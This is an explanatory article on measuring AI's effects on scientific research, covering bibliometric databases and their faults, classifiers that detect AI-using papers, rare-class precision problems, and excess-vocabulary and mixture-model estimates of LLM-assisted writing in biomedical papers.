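# Measuring AI's effects on research with bibliometrics and metascience

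## What an audit of AI's effects on research measures, and with what data

An audit of AI's effects on research estimates what AI has changed in the topics researchers choose, the work they cite, the papers they publish and the reviews they write. Its data come from the science of science, which studies research through records of papers, references, reviews, careers and grants. Citation indexes date from 1963, when Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations, as Borrego and Urbano recount in *OpenAlex* (2025). *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025) reviews the field's shift since then from counting citations and words towards using language models, which the field now also studies.

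### Basic terms

A paper's reference list names the earlier works its authors drew on, and each entry is a citation. If a 2024 paper on malaria nets lists a 2019 trial, the trial gains one citation. Papers linked by citations form a citation network. If papers A and B both cite C, and B also cites A, the network has three points and three links. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses the Semantic Scholar graph, which has 206 million papers and 2.4 billion citations, or about twelve links per paper.

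A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post publicly before any journal or conference has accepted it. It can reach readers within days, while a journal's decision takes months. Journals and conferences normally decide by peer review, in which other researchers assess the manuscript. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had 7,243 submissions and about 28,000 reviewers' reports, roughly four per paper.

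An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Suppose a passage on malaria nets gets (0.6, 0.8), one on mosquito control (0.8, 0.6) and one on galaxies (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives their cosine similarity when the squares of each list's entries add up to 1, as they do here. Malaria nets and mosquito control score 0.96, while malaria nets and galaxies score 0. Actual embeddings are much longer. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) uses 768 numbers per passage and counts two passages as a match only if their similarity is at least 0.84 and they share some vocabulary.

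### Four things people call "AI in research"

Geologists studying why the hillsides of one valley collapse after rain might train a neural network to find old landslides in satellite images, then write every sentence of their paper themselves. That paper is AI-augmented, because it uses AI as a research method. They might instead map the landslides on foot and ask ChatGPT to polish their English. The text is then LLM-assisted, because AI served as a writing aid, but the research involved no AI.

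The same geologists might not use AI at all, but a referee might paste their manuscript into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's report. AI has then acted as a reviewer, and the paper itself may carry no trace of it. Or the geologists might ask a language model for a formula that links rainfall to collapse, test it against field records by hand, and write up the result in their own words. AI is then the source of the result, because it supplied the central claim. The distinction between method and source is the least clear of these. The neural network processed data inside a procedure that people had designed, and people drew the conclusion, whereas the language model supplied the conclusion itself. Many papers will use AI in both ways.

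Each kind of AI involvement leaves traces in a different place, so a study designed to find one will usually miss the others. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, look for AI as a method in titles and abstracts, and acknowledge that they miss uses a paper's authors did not mention. The measure in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also depends on explicit references to AI methods, and does not cover AI used for writing, editing or ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues instead look for the statistical signature of LLM-assisted text in abstracts, so they would count the landslide paper, whose authors used a neural network but wrote the text themselves, as a paper without AI.

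Hao and colleagues associate AI with a narrower range of topics, while Kusumegi and colleagues associate it with citations to a more diverse set of works. Both findings can be right, because the two studies measured different uses of AI and different effects.

Even within one kind of involvement, the available measures can diverge. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) distinguish the volume of submissions, AI-shaped language, disclosed AI use, substantive AI contribution and the value of the resulting knowledge, and warn that these may change at different rates. For example, disclosed use could rise simply because journals began to require disclosure.

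### Exposure, outcome and counterfactual

Every audit has three parts. The exposure is the AI use whose effect the auditor wants to measure. The outcome is whatever that use may have changed, such as the number of papers or the spread of topics. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI use. Nobody can observe it, so the auditor must estimate it from a comparison group, an earlier trend or an experiment. For example, *CausalCite* (2023) measures a paper's influence by estimating how the later studies that built on it would have fared if nobody had ever published it.

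The choice of counterfactual can determine an audit's result. Nee and colleagues counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics section of arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, between January and August 2026. Their paper contains four estimates of the size of the surge in entries.

| What the 2026 count is compared with | Excess |
|---|---|
| The same months of 2025 (35,307 entries) | 33.5% |
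| The trend from January 2018 to November 2022, continued | 36.8% |
| The same trend, with its start moved to 2020 | 62.1% |
| A weighted mix of other arXiv sections (42,113 entries) | 11.9% |

The last row is a synthetic control. Nee and colleagues took eighteen other sections of arXiv and searched for weights, none negative and all adding up to one, that made the mix follow mathematics as closely as possible from 2018 through 2025. They then let the mix run on into 2026 and compared:

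$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{actual count}}{\text{counterfactual count}} - 1 = \frac{47{,}127}{42{,}113} - 1 \approx 0.119$$

This is the best of the four comparisons because it removes growth that all of arXiv shared, but it also removes any effect of AI that all of arXiv shared. If AI had raised output by 22% in mathematics and by 10% everywhere else, the estimated effect would be about 11%. The calculation also includes no measure of AI use, so, as Nee and colleagues say, the synthetic control identifies the anomaly but not the share of it that AI caused.

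Errors in identifying who uses AI can hide an effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers use AI and publish three papers each a year, while the other 800 publish two. A detector identifies half of the users and wrongly flags a tenth of the non-users. The flagged group then contains 100 users and 80 non-users and averages 2.56 papers, while everyone else averages 2.12. The measured difference is 0.43 papers, although the true difference is one.

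Detection errors can also create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose nobody uses AI, the detector wrongly flags 5% of papers, and the auditor treats anyone with a flagged paper as a user. About 10% of authors with two papers will count as users, compared with about 40% of those with ten, so AI use will appear to be correlated with high output. Kusumegi and colleagues date a researcher's adoption from the first flagged abstract. They compare authors before and after that date, which is much better than comparing flagged authors with the rest, but they acknowledge that the date may depend on productivity.

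*Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) uses references to AI papers as a proxy for AI knowledge, but notes that they do not fully capture actual use. Such a measure can count a chemist who cites a famous AI paper in passing and miss one who runs a model every day without citing any AI paper.

Errors in measuring outcomes are harder to notice. To test whether papers increasingly resemble earlier ones, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared every paper with a fixed 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. Searching everything published before each paper would have produced more accidental matches as the literature grew. If any earlier paper has a one in 10,000 chance of matching by accident, a search against 3,000 papers produces a match 26% of the time, and a search against 6,000 produces one 45% of the time. Resemblance would therefore appear to increase even if no one wrote differently.

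A bad comparison group is the most common way to get the counterfactual wrong. Ambitious researchers, for example, may adopt AI early and would have published more anyway. The auditor should then adjust for ambition, because it is a confounder, a cause of both AI adoption and publication. Adjusting for the wrong variable also biases the estimate. *Might Open Data lower research reproducibility?* (Klebel and Traag, 2024) describes a hypothetical model in which sharing data makes research more reproducible, but an analyst who looks only at published papers, and so adjusts for publication, finds the opposite.

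The same bias can affect audits of AI. For example, a journal might accept any paper that is either polished or sound. If it receives 100 papers that AI has polished and 100 rough ones, and half of each group is sound, it accepts all the polished papers and the 50 sound rough ones. Among accepted papers, 50% of the AI-polished ones are sound, compared with 100% of the rough ones. AI had no effect on soundness in this example, and the difference appears only because the comparison is restricted to published papers, which are what most databases contain.

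### The data sources

| Source | What it holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Free records of works in all fields, with authors, references and many abstracts | Many abstracts, references and affiliations; reviews; rejections |
| Web of Science | A selective index of journals, with fuller references | Full text; rejections; free access |
| PubMed | Records of biomedical papers, mostly with abstracts | Full text; most other fields |
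| PubMed Central | Full text of biomedical papers | Papers that publishers keep behind a paywall |
| arXiv | Full-text preprints in mathematics, physics, computer science and neighbouring fields | Reviews; journals' rejections; public reading logs |
| bioRxiv | Full-text preprints in biology | Most reviews; journals' rejections |
| SSRN | Working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities | Reviews; journals' rejections |
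| OpenReview | Submissions and reviews, including rejected papers at venues such as ICLR | Most fields outside machine learning |

Much of this research uses OpenAlex because anyone can download the whole database. A nonprofit launched it in 2022, soon after Microsoft retired a similar database. It draws heavily on Crossref, the agency with which publishers register their articles, and Crossref does not clean the data they send. Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex in November 2025 and found no abstract for 40% of its records and no references for 64%. Some of those documents have no references, but in other cases OpenAlex is missing references that exist. For example, it had only five of one article's nine references. They also report that, for the same 16.8 million recent publications, OpenAlex had 586 million references and Web of Science had 725 million.

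Other faults in OpenAlex affect particular outcomes. It splits the economist Claudia Goldin's publications across three author profiles, so a study of output per person would count her as three people. It classed 74% of 1,751 items with "new editor in chief" in the title as articles. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that OpenAlex included just over a third of China's core journals, so a finding about "science" based on OpenAlex is rather weak evidence about research published in Chinese.

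Rejected papers are the hardest data to find. Preprint servers contain papers that journals later rejected, but these aren't labeled. Kusumegi and colleagues used publication by June 2024 as a sign of a preprint's quality, which groups papers still under review with rejected ones. Their second test, on ICLR, is valuable because they had reviewers' scores for every submission, accepted or not.

Reading logs are rarer still. The same team had 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, along with the site each reader came from, so it could study what people read as well as what they cited. None of these databases include researchers' conversations with language models. The AI companies hold those logs, so most audits have to infer AI use from its traces.

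### When the database changes and science does not

In November 2025 OpenAlex launched a rewritten version called Walden, with what OpenAlex described as 190 million new works. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the number of journal articles per publication year in the old and new versions. The count for 2018 barely changed, but the count for 2024 rose by 3.2%. As a result, annual output grew 44% between 2018 and 2024 in the new version, compared with 39% in the old one. An auditor who switched versions midway could mistake the extra growth for an effect of ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. The new version also has about 16.5 million more references for articles from Elsevier, the largest publisher. Team sizes can change too. Summers (2025), in *Walden authorships*, noticed a paper whose author count had dropped from 601 to 100.

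OpenAlex's affiliation data is less complete for recent articles. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) examined more than 13 million articles from large commercial publishers. In the September 2025 version, 95% of records for articles from 2023 listed an affiliation, compared with 61% for articles from 2025. For Elsevier's 2025 articles in OpenAlex's Walden version, the figure was 6.3%. A chart of AI research by country based on these records would show a false, sharp drop in output.

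Missing abstracts matter most to audits that use abstracts to classify papers. Kramer reported in *More open abstracts?* (2024) that OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's paywalled articles in November 2022 and of Elsevier's, up to 11.5 million, in November 2024. Hao and colleagues describe OpenAlex as of March 2025, after both removals, and they dropped records with incomplete abstracts, so their sample probably contains few paywalled articles from these two large publishers. They checked their patterns against Web of Science, which offers some protection against the resulting bias.

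Dimensions, a commercial database, has had this problem too. It counted datasets from the publisher CABI as research articles, which made CABI appear to be the world's ninth-largest journal publisher in 2022 and disappear from the ranking in 2023, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2024).

Preprint servers also change their rules. In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review. In late 2025 and January 2026, arXiv also tightened its endorsement rules, under which established researchers vouch for newcomers. CERN Courier (2026) reported that by July 2026, authors who submitted unchecked LLM output risked a year's suspension.

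These tighter rules should have reduced submissions, so they cannot explain the surge in mathematics. But computer science is one of the eighteen sections in the synthetic control, and a rule that reduced its submissions would lower the counterfactual and exaggerate the excess in mathematics. Nee and colleagues reran the analysis leaving out one section at a time and found an excess of between 11.3% and 13.4%, so the computer science rule alone cannot account for the result. The endorsement rules are harder to rule out, because they could have deterred newcomers in several sections at once.

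## Finding the research that used AI as a method

Researchers usually identify AI-augmented papers from their titles and abstracts, either by searching for terms on a list or by training a program to sort the papers.

### Keyword lists

In *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, Gao and Wang (2023) extracted two- and three-word phrases from the titles and abstracts of papers that Microsoft's now-retired database had placed in five AI fields. They kept the phrases that matched the database's list of AI concepts, then counted any paper in any discipline that contained one of them as using AI. They acknowledge that some of these papers may only discuss AI.

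In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) started their list of AI terms with a few obvious ones, such as "machine learning". They used word2vec, a program that gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, to find the ten nearest neighbours of each term in AI papers on arXiv. AI researchers then removed ambiguous terms, such as "ML", which also means millilitre, and added others. The team repeated the cycle twice. Nearly 9% of papers from 2022 had at least one listed term in the abstract, but that figure includes papers by computer scientists developing AI and philosophers criticising it.

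Keyword lists also miss papers that describe AI in a field's own vocabulary. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) measured both these misses and false matches. Its 203 keywords include "image processing" and "objective function", which are common in research without AI. The paper compared the keyword results with a language model's classifications of 121,533 papers, based on their full text. All the papers were by researchers who had acknowledged using a supercomputer.

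| | Language model: AI | Language model: not AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword found | 8,692 | 2,254 |
| No keyword found | 5,312 | 105,275 |

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are true cases, and recall is the share of true cases that get flagged. F1 combines the two and lies closer to the lower one:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{8{,}692}{8{,}692 + 2{,}254} = 79.4\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8{,}692}{8{,}692 + 5{,}312} = 62.1\%$$

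$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 69.7\%$$

The false positive rate is 2.1% (2,254 of 107,529 non-AI papers). These figures depend on the language model's labels being correct. Bianchini and colleagues checked by hand 200 of the papers it labeled as AI and confirmed 195, which supports the precision figure more than the recall figure.

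### The classifier of Hao and colleagues

Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to avoid choosing keywords. They applied it to 41,298,433 English-language papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

The classifier combines two copies of BERT, a small language model that can learn to sort texts from labelled examples. One copy processes the title and the other the abstract. Each produces a probability that the paper used AI, and the classifier averages the two. Training had two stages:

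1. The team took 26,165 papers from eight AI journals and conferences as examples of AI papers, and 291,035 random papers from other venues as examples of non-AI papers. All were in the six disciplines. They trained both models on 90% of these papers and used the rest to select the best versions.
2. They ran this rough classifier on all of OpenAlex and averaged its scores for each journal or conference. Venues with an average above 80% and more than 100 papers joined the list of AI venues, as did any with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in the name. The team then trained the models again, on 31,311 papers from the new list and 231,258 others.

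The final classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

The training labels are based on where a paper appeared, which is only a rough guide to whether it used AI. If 0.75% of the random papers used AI, about 2,200 of the "non-AI" examples in the first stage had the wrong label. The classifier also learned the language of papers in AI venues, so it probably does worse on a paper by an ecologist who uses machine learning but describes it in the language of ecology. Hao and colleagues show one false positive, a geology paper about deep uncertainty, where the model gave heavy weight to the words "representing" and "deep".

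A newer approach is to use a general-purpose language model for this task. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) did this for 227 million works. The model first copied the sentences in each abstract that described the study's methods. In a second pass, it listed the methods in those sentences and labelled each as AI or not. This should exclude many papers that only discuss AI, although the model still made errors on some reviews of AI applications and on terms such as "artificial limb".

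### What the experts agreed on

To test their classifier, Hao and colleagues had twelve experts label 1,320 papers, 220 from each discipline. Three experts judged each paper without seeing the classifier's verdict, and the majority decided. The team measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of pairs of labels on the same paper that agree, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.964. If half of their labels were "AI", chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean that 98.2% of pairs agreed.

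High agreement shows that the experts applied the same standard, which could still be wrong. All twelve had a background in electrical engineering and computer science, and they answered one broad question, whether each paper was an AI paper. Castro-Torres and colleagues used coders from engineering, the social sciences and the life sciences, who had to identify the methods in an abstract and decide which were AI. These coders' agreement was only 0.64 on a similar scale.

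Hao and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.875 against the experts' majority labels. They do not report precision and recall separately, an omission that matters a great deal because the papers they are looking for are rare.

### The rare-class problem

Suppose 750 of 100,000 papers used AI, a prevalence of 0.75%. A classifier with 87.5% recall finds 656 of them. If it also has a false positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 993 of the other 99,250 papers. Only 656 of the 1,649 flagged papers, or 40%, are true cases. In general, with prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$:

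$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

A classifier's precision also depends on the share of papers in the literature that involve AI. Bianchini and colleagues' keywords had 79.4% precision in a sample where that share was 11.5%. With the same recall and false positive rate, their precision would be 18% if the share were 0.75%. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem, because at that share a program that labelled every paper "non-AI" would be right 99.25% of the time.

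The 1% false positive rate is only an illustration. Hao and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.75% of all papers, so its false positive rate cannot be much above that even if every flag was wrong. If its precision was 87.5%, it wrongly flagged only about 39,000 of some 41 million non-AI papers, a rate of about 0.09%.

For comparisons between AI and non-AI papers, low precision does far more damage than low recall. If errors are random, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by

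$$\text{precision} - \text{share of AI papers among the unflagged}$$

At 40% precision, an audit would measure only about 40% of the true difference. With a classifier that made no false flags but missed half of the AI papers, the audit would measure more than 99% of it, because the missed papers would be a tiny part of the comparison group. However, that classifier would underestimate prevalence by half. Real errors are unlikely to be random, so they could also exaggerate a difference.

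### How the test papers were chosen

Hao and colleagues write that they sampled the 1,320 papers at random. A purely random sample of that size would contain about ten AI papers, but their own results show that it had many more. F1 can also be written in terms of counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true positives}}{2 \times \text{true positives} + \text{false positives} + \text{false negatives}}$$

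One group included 16 geology papers from 2023 or later and had an F1 of 0.941, which only eight true positives and one error can produce (16/17). Another included 60 medical papers from before 2015 and had an F1 of 0.978, which requires at least 22 true positives. At 0.75% prevalence, a random sample of either size would be expected to contain less than one AI paper. The team must have deliberately included extra AI papers, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives the rule for selecting them.

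The meaning of the F1 depends on that rule. If the team chose papers by whether the classifier had flagged them, for example half flagged and half unflagged, the sample gives a fair estimate of precision but inflates recall. If they found the extra AI papers some other way, such as through AI venues, the sample inflates precision. Either way, an F1 of 0.875 in this sample does not imply 87.5% precision among the 310,957 flagged papers.

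A sample of 1,320 papers is also too small to confirm a false positive rate as low as 0.09%. Even if all of them were non-AI papers and the classifier made no mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.23%, which would mean about 93,000 false flags and a precision of 70%.

Castro-Torres and colleagues are more open about their sampling. They chose 911 abstracts so that about a third came from each of the model's three verdicts: AI methods, other methods and no methods. Precision was 83.0% and recall 96.2% against the labels that the coders agreed among themselves. The precision estimate is reasonable, but the recall estimate is far too high for the literature as a whole, because unflagged abstracts are much more common there than in the sample. The reported figures imply that the model missed AI in roughly 1.6% of unflagged abstracts. In a literature where it flags 2% of abstracts,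 recall would be only about 50%.

They also report a percentage of false negatives seven times that of false positives, and conclude that they probably didn't overestimate AI adoption. But false positives must outnumber false negatives when precision is lower than recall, so they seem to have swapped the two labels.

The best outside evidence on the precision of the Hao classifier comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They used the classifier to measure how often the scientists in their survey had worked with AI, and checked its results against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini also classified 80.0% of the flagged papers as using AI. Most of the disagreements were over papers about AI, which the classifier counted and Gemini did not. This suggests that precision is well above the 40% in the illustration, but the evidence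 is limited because Gemini had only the same titles and abstracts, and the survey included social scientists, whom Hao and colleagues left out. A better test would be for people to label a random sample of the flagged papers. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate precision to within about three or four percentage points.

### A category that keeps changing

Even a perfect classifier would need a definition of AI, and the methods that people call AI have changed. Hao and colleagues counted the methods named in the abstracts of the papers they flagged.

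| Period | Most common methods |
|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Expert systems, artificial neural networks, knowledge bases |
| 2006–2010 | Support vector machines, artificial neural networks, principal component analysis |
| 2016–2020 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, random forests |
| 2025 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, large language models |

Expert systems follow rules that people wrote, while convolutional networks learn to recognise patterns, usually in images. Principal component analysis condenses many correlated measurements into a few, and statisticians used it long before anyone called it AI. Castro-Torres and colleagues list it as a statistical method, not as AI. A chemist who used it to analyse spectra in 1995 might therefore count as an AI user in one audit and not in the other. Some of the flagged papers that mention it may also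 have used a neural network. But Hao and colleagues give a 2006 medical paper as an example of one correctly classified as AI, and the model gave heavy weight to its mention of "independent component analysis", a closely related technique.

An average over 1980 to 2025 combines the effects of very different tools. Hao and colleagues link AI to narrower topics, more citations and faster careers, but these findings may not apply to language models. They repeated most of their analyses on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got consistent results. But convolutional networks and support vector machines were still the most common methods in those years, so the repeated analyses are weak evidence about language models.

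### AI use that abstracts leave out

Castro-Torres and colleagues analysed 347,522 articles from the journal PLOS ONE to estimate how much use of AI a search of abstracts misses. They found AI methods in 2.1% of the articles when they used abstracts and in 7.6% when they used the full text. In the social sciences and humanities, the figures were 2.4% and 11.2%.

The full-text results were not checked for false positives, so the true gap could be considerably smaller. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of non-AI articles, those errors would account for more than a third of the 7.6%. Neither figure includes AI use that authors didn't mention, such as having a chatbot write the analysis code.

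The two methods also give different growth rates. Between the period up to 2019 and the years 2020 to 2024, the share of articles with AI roughly quadrupled by abstracts, from 1.1% to 4.6%, but only roughly doubled by full text, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Castro-Torres and colleagues had expected authors to mention AI less often in abstracts as it became routine. These figures suggest the opposite, and some of the growth in abstracts probably reflects authors' greater readiness to advertise AI. The researchers consider the two trends consistent because both rise, but the difference is large for an auditor who wants to know how fast AI use grew.

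## Estimating how much of the literature was written with language models

Researchers often name AI in a paper when it is part of their method, but they seldom disclose using a language model to write. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that only two of 200 inspected computer science papers, posted to arXiv in February 2024, disclosed it. Estimates therefore have to rely on wording, which is poor evidence for any single paper because people also use the words that language models favor, such as "crucial" and "delve".

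A large set of papers is much better evidence. Suppose "crucial" appeared in 10% of abstracts every year until 2022 and now appears in 15%. Something changed the wording of at least 5% of all abstracts, although nobody can tell which of the abstracts containing the word passed through a language model. People's own use of the word is a false positive rate, which the auditor can measure in papers from before ChatGPT and subtract. Chance would explain almost none of the increase, because PubMed gains more than a million abstracts a year, and with that many, a share of 15% has a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point.

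### Excess vocabulary

Epidemiologists estimated how many people Covid killed by comparing total deaths with the number normally expected, without having to determine the cause of each death. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues applied the same idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They took 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to estimate each word's expected share in 2024, leaving out 2023 because language models could already have affected it.

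The frequency gap is the actual share of abstracts containing a word minus the expected share. It highlights common words such as "potential", which had a gap of 5.2 percentage points in 2024. The frequency ratio is the actual share divided by the expected share. It highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected.

Words also become popular for reasons unrelated to AI, so the team ran the same analysis on earlier years. The pandemic produced up to 190 words with unusual growth in a single year, and 2024 produced 454. The pandemic words were nearly all about subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, which could appear in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic would not make authors in every field write "underscores", so language models are by far the best explanation.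 These 379 words serve as marker words, which are ordinary words that language models use more often than human authors did before 2023.

### From a word's frequency to a share of papers

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from an equation that describes any mixed set of papers. Let β be the share of papers that had help from a language model, $p_{\text{human}}$ the share of unassisted papers that contain a given marker word, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ the share of assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

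$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}$$

Solving for β gives

$$\beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}$$

The auditor can count q and estimate $p_{\text{human}}$ from the trend before ChatGPT. Nobody knows $p_{\text{LLM}}$, because it depends on which models researchers used and what they asked for. But it is a share, so it cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible, which gives a lower bound. Leaving out the denominator gives a weaker one:

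$$q - p_{\text{human}} \;\le\; \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}} \;\le\; \beta$$

The weaker bound is the frequency gap that Kobak and colleagues used. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in PubMed Central, and the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The gap implies that at least 17% of abstracts had help. The tighter bound is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = \frac{0.17}{0.67} \approx 25\%$$

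The difference arises because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap does not count the assisted abstracts among them. Even 25% is right only if every assisted abstract contains the word. If 70% of them did, the true share would be 0.17/0.37, or 46%.

### Combining marker words

Searching for a set of words finds assisted papers that a single word misses. The auditor counts the papers that contain at least one word from the set and applies the same formulas. Kobak and colleagues built one set of 291 rarer style words, which gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and another of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "insights", which gave a gap of 13.4 points. They averaged the two gaps and estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 were written with the help of language models.

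To find the most informative set, Holzwarth and colleagues sorted the 379 marker words by frequency and tried 19 cut-offs, each time keeping only the words below the cut-off. The 200 rarest words gave a bound of 11% for abstracts from December 2025, less than "these" gives by itself, because many assisted abstracts contain none of them. As the cut-off rises, the set includes more common words, until almost every assisted paper contains at least one. $p_{\text{LLM}}$ then approaches 1, and the bound approaches the true share.

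But $p_{\text{human}}$ also rises towards 1, which magnifies small errors in predicting it. Suppose a set appears in 99.6% of papers and the trend predicts 99.0%. The bound is 0.006/0.010, or 60%. If the correct prediction was 99.2%, the bound falls to 50%, and if it was 98.8%, it rises to 67%. The team therefore discarded sets whose estimate had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and used the highest remaining bound as its estimate of β.

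Anyone who reuses the method should not copy the paper's formula for that standard error, which omits the squares that the calculation needs. The correct version is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{(1-p_{\text{human}})^2} + \frac{(1-q)^2\,\text{Var}(p_{\text{human}})}{(1-p_{\text{human}})^4}$$

The published standard errors for some countries are too large to have come from the printed formula, so the formula probably contains a misprint that didn't affect the results.

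To test the procedure, the team simulated 100,000 texts and 500 marker words. Each word had a known frequency in human text, about 4% on average, and was 1.5 to 6 times as frequent in LLM-assisted text. The team varied the true share of assisted texts from 0 to 100%. The procedure's estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share, while the simple frequency gap underestimated it by a wide margin.

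The simulation tests the arithmetic well, but it is easier than real data in two respects. It drew each word independently, so an assisted text was almost certain to contain some marker word. In practice, marker words cluster, and a lightly edited paper may contain none. The simulation also took $p_{\text{human}}$ directly from simulated texts written before the change, so it did not test whether a trend from 2018 to 2022 still holds in 2025.

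### Results by date, section and country

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, published between 2017 and 2025. The last column of the table uses random excerpts of 255 words, the length of a typical abstract.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | Excerpts, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
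| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

By December 2025, about 89% of papers had some LLM-assisted text. Language models wrote a smaller share of the text itself. A random excerpt from a full paper had a 40% chance of showing assistance, and even then might contain only one edited sentence. With so few unassisted papers left, it is getting harder to compare them with assisted ones, and those that remain may be unusual in other ways.

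Excerpts allow a fairer comparison than whole sections, because longer sections give authors more opportunities to use a language model. In the excerpts, assistance appears about twice as often in the Discussion (68%) as in the Methods (32%). The figure for whole Methods sections is 54%, which suggests that authors had help with parts of the section and wrote the rest themselves.

The estimates for 2025 differ greatly by the first author's country: 85% in South Korea, 82% in China, 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all others. A difference in this direction is unsurprising, since authors who write in a second language have more to gain from a language model, but its size is much less certain.

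To compare countries, the team used one fixed set of 251 marker words. The share of South Korean papers containing at least one of them rose from 72% in 2022 to 96% in 2025. The British share rose only from 91% to 95%, because British authors already used these words. The published figures imply that the trend predicted about 93% for Britain in 2025, so the British estimate of 28% depends on a difference of two percentage points. If 2% of assisted papers contained none of the words, the British estimate would rise to about 39%, while the South Korean one would rise only from 85% to 92%. British authors may also be better at deleting words that sound like ChatGPT, as Kobak and colleagues suggest of native speakers in general.

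All these figures come from open-access biomedical papers with separate sections for introduction, methods, results and discussion. The team excluded more than three-quarters of the PubMed Central records it downloaded, mostly because they lacked this structure or were too short. The 89% therefore can't be extrapolated to mathematics or history.

### The mixture model

Liang and colleagues use the same equation but measure $p_{\text{LLM}}$ instead of replacing it with 1. To do so, they need text that they know a language model wrote. They proceed in four steps:

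1. They take paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT, have a language model reduce each paragraph to an outline, and have it write a new paragraph from the outline. The content stays roughly the same, so any difference is in the wording.
2. For every word *t* in the vocabulary, they count the share of human sentences that contain it, $h_t$, and the share of generated sentences that contain it, $g_t$.
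3. They use these shares to calculate how probable each sentence *X* in the papers under study would be if a human had written it, *H(X)*, and if a language model had, *G(X)*. The calculation treats words as independent:

$$H(X) = \prod_{t \in X} h_t \prod_{t \notin X} (1 - h_t)$$

*G(X)* has the same form, with $g_t$ in place of $h_t$.

4. They choose the share α of generated sentences that makes the whole collection most probable:

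$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)\,H(X_i) + \alpha\,G(X_i)\big]$$

With a single word, this reduces to the earlier equation. If "crucial" appears in 2% of human-written sentences, 10% of generated ones, and 4% of those in the papers under study, then α = (4 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 25%. Using the whole vocabulary makes the estimate more stable.

To validate their method, Liang and colleagues mixed known proportions of generated text, from 0 to 25%, into papers from January to November 2022. The estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true proportions. The generated text in these tests apparently came from the same procedure as the text used to fit the model, so the tests do not show how accurate the estimates are for text generated with other prompts.

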